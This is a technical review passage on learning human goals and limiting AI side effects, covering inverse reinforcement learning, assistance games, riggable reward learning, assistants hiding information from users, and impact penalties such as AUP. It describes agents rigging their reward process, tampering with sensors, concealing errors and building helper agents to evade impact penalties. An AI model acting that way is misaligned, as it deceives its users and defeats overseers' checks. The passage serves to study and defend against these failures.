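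## Learning a goal over world states from human behaviour

A designer who can't say which states of the world are good could have a system infer this from what people do. Someone who locks a diamond in a safe every evening probably wants to keep it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward function that would explain such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the system learns behaviour that earns it.

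Economists have long used a similar method, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that an inferred reward function can predict what people would do in circumstances without a close precedent, such as after a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captures how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

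### Assistance games

A helpful robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers. A person's behaviour in the morning may show a desire for coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a game in which the human and the robot both try to maximise the human's reward. Later work calls it an *assistance game*:

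1. The game starts in a world state s with a reward parameter θ. Both players know how probable each starting point is, but only the human observes θ.
2. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and see what the other did.
3. The step is worth R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) to both of them, and the world moves to a new state.

The robot's policy takes states and actions as input, but not rewards, so the robot has no reward signal to overwrite and has to learn about θ from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ to play its part in an optimal pair of policies.

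In an example from "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out considering all values equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

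Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do the task as well as they can, so it would misinterpret this kind of teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy. In the example, two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5 if the human ignores the robot, but above about 0.55 if the human is teaching it.

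Early experiments with assistance games used about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms with guaranteed limits on regret for a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change between rounds.

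### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell recognised when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

A less obvious example is *potential shaping*, which assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. These additions cancel along any path, except for −Φ(s₀) from the starting state, which the agent can't change. For example, if γ = 1, one reward function might give a commuter 5 for reaching the office, while another gives 2 for reaching the station and 3 for going on to the office, and subtracts 2 for going back home from the station. The same routes are best under both functions.

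According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour can identify a reward function only up to such changes without further assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. In that setting, the data also do not determine the reward for anything that has probability zero under the expert's policy.

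In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, assuming that the learner sees the full state and has unlimited data. In the table, a "step" is a state, an action and the state that follows.

| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
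| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices of action in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |
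| Error-free rankings of parts of trajectories | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

Under the usual formula for raters' choices, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, which show only the order of the options, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are in reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 2 and 3. But an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 1.5, which is more than the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and less under the second.

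Despite this ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data was collected. Error-free rankings are an exception, for the reason illustrated by the gamble.

The ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose a museum that borrows the diamond returns it half the time, and the owner's choices show that lending has an average reward of 0.5. The reward could be 1 if the diamond comes back and 0 if it doesn't, or the other way round. If the museum becomes more careful and returns the diamond 90% of the time, the average reward for lending is 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences have changed, a learned reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give the action any value. The proof allows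 the reward for a step to depend on the starting state, the action and the result together, so a learner that can safely assume a simpler form faces less ambiguity. Data from several environments also help, but different kinds of data from one environment tend to share the same ambiguities.

### Separating values from mistakes

So far, the learner has been given a model of how the person chooses. Without one, there is a more basic ambiguity, because the same choices can fit opposite preferences. If someone always picks tea over coffee, she may prefer tea and choose well, or she may prefer coffee and always choose badly.

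*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The learner sees only π = p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, so even a learner that can predict everything the person would do can't tell what the person wants. Whatever the learner then does to help, its regret under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest possible regret. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner may be odd in all of them.

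Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse here. Given a program that reproduces the person's behaviour, a few extra instructions turn it into any of three absurd explanations:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment.
- She wants the opposite and always picks the worst action.
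- She wants nothing and acts from fixed rules.

A realistic explanation of human behaviour has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the learner found a realistic explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner would give an opposite one of about the same length.

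These claims depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that realistic explanations are long. But people judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they did not learn from observation alone, and that a learner needs some of these assumptions too.

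Such assumptions easily go unnoticed in the standard formula for noisy choice. Machine learning researchers often interpret a less preferred choice as a mistake. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that people choose optimally using information the analyst lacks. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella on 88% of cloudy mornings. On the other mornings she may have forgotten it, or she may have seen a better forecast. An assistant should hand her the umbrella if she forgot it, but leave her alone if she saw a better forecast.

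*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misperceive how well things turn out. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and a user remembers half of its failures as successes. To this user, the option seems to succeed 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7). If the same bias affects every option, the user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really have these higher success rates, so an observer who sees only actions can't tell the two users apart.

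An intervention can help if the bias grows with the user's confidence, as in confirmation bias. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a confident biased user explains the failures away and continues. After enough forced failures, the user's next choice reveals their type with as small an error as the observer likes, provided the user was confident enough initially. The test can be useless for a bias that doesn't depend on confidence. It also requires the observer to know how users learn and what form their bias takes, so it relies on assumptions about the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

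Imperfect behaviour can still narrow down the goal if the learner knows roughly how imperfect it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) pairs each demonstrator with a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. It proves that if, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's behaviour would rule it out, then a finite number of demonstrators is enough to rule them all out. Someone still has to supply the limits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate either ambiguity or wrong models of behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains.

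### When the learner can influence its evidence

A system that acts while it is still learning its goal may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor brings 1 if medicine is. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother, even if asking her reduces its reward by 1 whichever goal is right.

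Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history is evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess agent plays White or Black, and its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The agent is still equally likely to end up with the goal of White winning or Black winning, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

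In an experiment, an agent on a small grid could walk to money, a stethoscope or either parent, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct. An ordinary agent split its belief evenly until it asked a parent, then adopted that parent's answer. A second agent pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent gets | Second agent gets |
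|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it knows either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and takes the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The second agent's advantage depends partly on counting the mother's answer as correct, but the ordinary agent fails by any reasonable standard when it avoids asking parents who agree.

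### Protecting the learning process

In Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats its reward reading as evidence about an unknown utility function. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reading of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain of that function, and so it values this plan at 1.

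To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter permit an action only if every state s it might lead to satisfies

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

B is the probability of each reading according to the agent's model of the world, including its sensors. C is the probability of each reward according to its beliefs about the utility function. If the agent plans to lose with the sensor fixed to read 1, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with a working sensor is worth (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. Designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, but they must construct B and C so that the two agree whenever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter have only a tentative method for doing this, and their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

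Another design treats the intended reward function as a fixed hidden variable, as assistance games do. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning*. The agent can't change the variable, so under certain assumptions its only reason to influence people's feedback is to make it more informative. The design's weakness is the *likelihood*, the rule for how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible goal. The agent never observes the true goal, so it can't learn this rule from data, and a designer has to supply it. Suppose the rule is that owners approve of 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. One approval then raises the agent's confidence in a plan from 50% to 90%, even if the owner approved only because of a misleading description. A wrong rule can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent might also forcefully interrogate people to get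 more information.

A third design needs no likelihood because it uses the reward function people would have given the agent if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the message itself. If the goal is instead what someone *would have written* had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing a message. The second agent in the experiment with the parents used this method.

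This design requires the agent to predict events that never happen, which may take a great deal of computation. It also works only if the agent can learn how people give feedback and if people would give it in the same way under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. In the diamond room, for example, an owner might object to a photograph only after seeing the system hang it up, so the objection would never arise under a policy of doing nothing. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" a "parent".

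### Helpful assistants that hide information

These designs address an agent that interferes with its own evidence, but an assistant might also interfere with what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this in assistance games where the human and the assistant each see only part of the state. The assistant's goal is exactly the human's reward, so any interference is for the human's benefit.

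They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing the state. For instance, a complete list is more informative than a shortened one if anyone with the complete list could shorten it the same way.

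An assistant that shares the user's goal can have a reason to reveal its errors. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, which succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, the user runs the experiment only after a successful install, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, whereas training on a rater's impressions can teach an assistant to hide its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

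An assistant can have a reason to interfere with what a user observes when it has private information to pass on. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. There are five, and only the assistant knows which two are compatible with the user's other software. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Each removal is an interfering action because the full list is more informative about what is available. The assistant no longer has this incentive if it can tell the user which versions are compatible.

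A user who knows the assistant's policy learns something from the shortened list that the full list would not reveal. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes in this sense if a different policy at some step would have the same effects on the state and the reward but give more information to a human who knows the policy. Removing exactly the incompatible versions doesn't count. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can degrade the new observations to match the old ones and act as before, so the pair does equally well. The proof also has to show that the switching eventually ends.

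The theorem assumes that the human adapts to the assistant, but people may not. If they don't, an assistant may interfere to *query preferences*. Suppose a user picks one of two computers for a job, and later the assistant has to pick one for her. She cares a lot whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary processors. Both computers on offer are of the ordinary kind, so her choice would reveal only which company she prefers. The assistant can learn which type of processor she prefers by making one of the computers look like a graphics computer.

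This is interference at the level of the policy as well as the action. She could make it unnecessary by using her choice as a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics", but they would have to agree on the code, and she might have to take the computer she likes less. If both can send messages freely, some optimal pair of policies needs neither interference nor codes. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, because the information has to go from her to the assistant. The forced failures that Biechy and colleagues propose are similar to interference, since they also change what a user experiences in order to learn about the user.

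*Easing a noisy choice* is another reason to interfere, even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, and a short summary shows only which is better. If the user follows the standard formula for noisy choice with β = 1, the results are as follows:

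| What the user reads | Values she compares | Chance of choosing correctly | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual's overall average is 3.86, so the assistant does better by showing the summary. For a user who never makes mistakes, both would give 4 and the assistant would have no incentive to prefer the summary. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but this calculation doesn't include length. The summary scores higher because, under the formula, people choose carelessly when little is at stake, so the result depends on whether real people choose that way.

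Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how an assistant's interference affects the value of a buyer's choice. The buyer chose among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer saw only the first number for each product, while the assistant saw the second number for some of them and could hide products. When the buyer chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. With a more careful buyer, hiding too many products wasted what the buyer knew. An assistant without private information did worse with each additional product it hid, while assistants with more private information gained more from hiding products.

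Free communication would remove much of the need for interference, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues did not test their theory on human subjects, and finding optimal pairs of policies is extremely hard in general. They call the behaviour interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A user who doesn't know the policy can't rely on this, and a list shortened by a helpful assistant may look just like one shortened by an unhelpful assistant. Emmons and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

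## Penalties for changing the world

Learning everything that people value is hard, and a designer may need a working system before anyone has managed it. The designer can instead give the system a simple task and an *impact penalty*, which subtracts points for changing anything else. The diamond's owner, for example, also wants the floor, the furniture and the neighbours left alone, but could never list everything a guard should not disturb. The penalty is meant to protect these things without a list.

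### A baseline and a measure of deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. The *baseline* s′ is the state that serves as the standard of comparison, and the *deviation measure* d gives a number for how far the current state departs from it. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

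where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase that stands on its shortest path, because breaking it would save only a little time. But it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but a penalty measured from it also covers changes the agent didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

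The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to interfere, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. It can avoid these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

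*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for each action. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, it receives no penalty when the vase hits the ground, because by then the vase would break whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore has to compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent acts and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle throughout. These predictions are called *inaction rollouts*.

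Doing nothing is also not always a sensible default. If the driver of a car does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car adds no damage beyond what would be expected from doing nothing.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with *relative reachability*:

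d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(ρ(s′ₜ; s) − ρ(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and ρ(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. If the shortest route takes N steps, ρ is γᴺ. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and an unreachable one has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, and it takes the full world state as input.

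*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a now, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues gave every world state a random value under each auxiliary function, so that version also takes states as input. But the formula works equally well with auxiliary functions that score an image or a learned feature. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent incurs a penalty for avoiding shutdown.

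Lost options matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build their method on this idea. The agent earns a bonus proportional to

Σᵢ F(i) · γ^(Nᵢ(s))

where task i is to reach a particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take. Every state is an equally likely task, so this bonus also depends on full states.

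By itself, the bonus gives the agent a reason to save the sushi for later tasks. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that starts each future task from the state inaction would have produced. It then replaces the exponent with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the agent gets no bonus for saving it. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

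The reference agent follows the inaction baseline from the start of the episode, because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. For example, an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. A baseline from the start of the episode gives it that incentive, but can also make an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent undoes its own effect, because the penalty doesn't distinguish effects people wanted from effects they didn't.

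### A vase and a camera

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with two vases. One stands in front of a camera, and the other is behind a screen, where the camera can't see it. The robot can't mend a vase, and if it turns the camera to the wall, the camera locks there. AUP uses a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 or 0 at the end of the day, and λ is 1. The penalties are as follows:

| Action | Goal: "the picture shows an intact vase" | Goal: "both vases are intact" |
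|---|---|---|
| Break the vase behind the screen | 0 | 1 |
| Turn the camera to the wall | 1 | 0 |
| Break the vase in view | 1 | 1 |

With the goal about the picture, the robot receives no penalty for breaking the hidden vase, but a full point for turning the camera, although nothing broke. Even the result in the last row can change, because AUP depends on what the robot *could* still achieve. Suppose the room contains a photograph of an intact vase that the robot could hold in front of the lens. The goal about the picture then stays attainable after the real vase breaks, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase in view, even if it never uses the photograph.

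The goal about the vases penalizes the robot as the owner wants, but someone has to supply the variable and choose the penalty's weight, λ. If the variable comes from a learned model, the data may not identify it. To see why the weight matters, suppose the robot gains 0.3 in reward by walking through the hidden vase. A penalty of 1 prevents this. But if the goal about the vases is one of 30 auxiliary goals and the other 29 are unaffected, the penalty is only λ/30, so the robot breaks the vase unless λ is above 9. A weight that large could deter the robot from many harmless actions.

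Relative reachability avoids the choice by counting all states equally, but this distorts the penalty in another way. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a room, the robot can set each of them freely, and γ is 1, so that travel time doesn't matter. Permanently breaking a vase or scratching the floor would make half of all states unreachable, so either one alone adds a penalty of 0.5. Each further irreversible change halves the number of states still reachable, so after ten permanent scratches, breaking the vase adds only 1/2,048. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but this again requires the system to learn what people value.

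### Billions of coarse variables

On the finest scale, an AI system changes the world whatever it does, because particles end up in different places and the differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore compare only coarse descriptions of the world. They would choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Let X be the event that someone successfully switches the AI on, and let V_w be the values of these variables in a possible world w. The penalty is

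R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

and the AI maximises u − μR, where u is a bounded score for its task and μ is the weight. Designers have to leave out variables that are too closely tied to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

Consequences that the AI can't foresee hardly count, because R compares probabilities. Suppose the AI serves breakfast to a capricious voter who then decides a close election. Beforehand, the probability of each result was about the same whether or not the AI served the breakfast.

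The formula is better suited to sweeping changes than to small ones such as a broken vase. If the condition of a vase is the only variable, breaking it gives R = 1. With 30 more variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, every combination of their values has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so breaking the vase changes the probability of any complete description by less than a billionth. An AI that took control of all 31 variables could make one description almost certain, and R would be close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could also work. Their main concern is an AI that gains great power.

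Some of their variables could be observations. For instance, the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire. They consider this harmless because the AI would have to keep a huge number of such variables steady at once. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could set all the variables to any values, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful. The AI also calculates R with its own probability estimates. If the designers define R carelessly, the AI could lower it by changing how it processes its inputs, which would be another form of tampering.

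A strict penalty can block useful effects too. Designers could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something, but the first thing it does might already be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest allowing specific effects. In one example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

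### Experiments on grids and in SafeLife

The first tests used grid worlds of a few squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs, with a score of 1 for the intended behaviour and 0 for the unwanted one. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline and nearly 1 with either inaction baseline. On the belt with the vase, relative reachability with discounting scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because agents put the vase back. In a third world, an agent that took the quickest route pushed a box permanently into a corner, while a longer route left the box movable. The simple measure of unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline, while the other two measures scored nearly 1. However, the team tried eight values of β and kept the one with the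 best true score, which a designer who can't measure side effects could not do.

Turner and colleagues compared penalties on five grids in 2019. AUP with 30 random auxiliary goals behaved as intended on all five, relative reachability on three, and an agent without a penalty on two. On one grid, five random goals were enough. They attribute AUP's success to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect that relative reachability would also pass with these choices. The AUP agent that passed on all five grids had a perfect model of each grid, and a version without one failed on one grid.

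This experiment also shows how narrow the useful range of weights can be. The paper divides the penalty by the total reward attainable under the auxiliary goals. Finishing the task ended the episode and made all these goals unattainable, so its penalty was exactly λ. With a task reward of 1 and λ = 0.67, finishing still gave a net reward of 0.33, but with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

To test the future-tasks method, Krakovna and colleagues added versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collecting coins can push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. The future-task agents in the table used a neural network to estimate the bonus.

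| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the start reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Calculating the bonus exactly, with the reference agent, avoided all unwanted events in the first four worlds but ran out of memory with three boxes.

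Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and its side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. AUP used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the game screens into one number, which served as that reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase this number before it began training with the penalty.

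| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with random new yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

The size of AUP's benefit varied between tests. In a separate test of different settings on the easy version, its default settings earned 98% of the ordinary reward with just over half the side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. When λ was large enough, the agent stopped moving. A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its initial value, reduced side effects more on two of the tasks but also lowered the reward more. When yellow cells appeared at random, agents with that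 penalty usually earned no reward.

AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife with an auxiliary reward that depended on images of the game. This gives only limited support for observation-based penalties, because the game's screen shows the cells accurately and the agent has no camera to turn away. Turner and colleagues noted that they had not tested AUP in partially observable settings, and that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its auxiliary values.

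### Later work on side effects

More recent studies have adapted the idea without settling which variables a penalty should protect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine how an action would change the values of various states, compared with doing nothing at that step, and penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions. It also helps with the choice of the weight λ by adjusting it while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the guarantee can cover only outcomes that a person or system detects as undesirable, so it would not cover damage to the vase behind the screen if detection relied on the camera.

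*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a penalty for harmful favours to language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. The penalty reduced harm among the "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Unlike AUP, this penalty requires someone to specify what counts as harm. The paper also tested an automatic check that reported errors caused by an agent's earlier changes. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours more safely.

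### Evasion through a helper

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what *the agent* could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows that an agent can exploit this by building a second agent. Under the stepwise baseline, an idle agent never incurs a penalty, because the penalty compares its action with doing nothing. So the agent can build a helper and then stay idle while the helper does the work.

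The agent also has to build the helper without incurring a penalty. In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the agent programs the helper to wait two turns before it acts. Throughout construction, the agent can still walk to the button as quickly as before, so the penalty is zero.

Inaction rollouts make this harder because they include the helper's later actions in the predicted futures, but they don't stop the agent from gaining power through the helper. Suppose the agent starts eight squares from the red button, and the shortest route to its real goal passes beside the button. With γ = 0.9, the button is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 from the starting square and 0.9 from the square beside it, so taking the short route brings a penalty of up to 0.47 times the penalty weight. If a helper takes that route while the agent stays put, the button's value to the agent remains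 0.43 and the agent incurs no penalty. The agent does have to give up some control, because if it could order the helper onto the button, the helper's position would count as the agent's own ability.

This argument applies equally whether the auxiliary goal is about the button itself or a picture of it. The direction of change that a measure penalises matters more. With a baseline of inaction from the start, a measure that penalises losses still works, because a helper that destroys things also reduces what the agent could reach. Armstrong therefore thinks helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve options. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables also count changes made by a helper.

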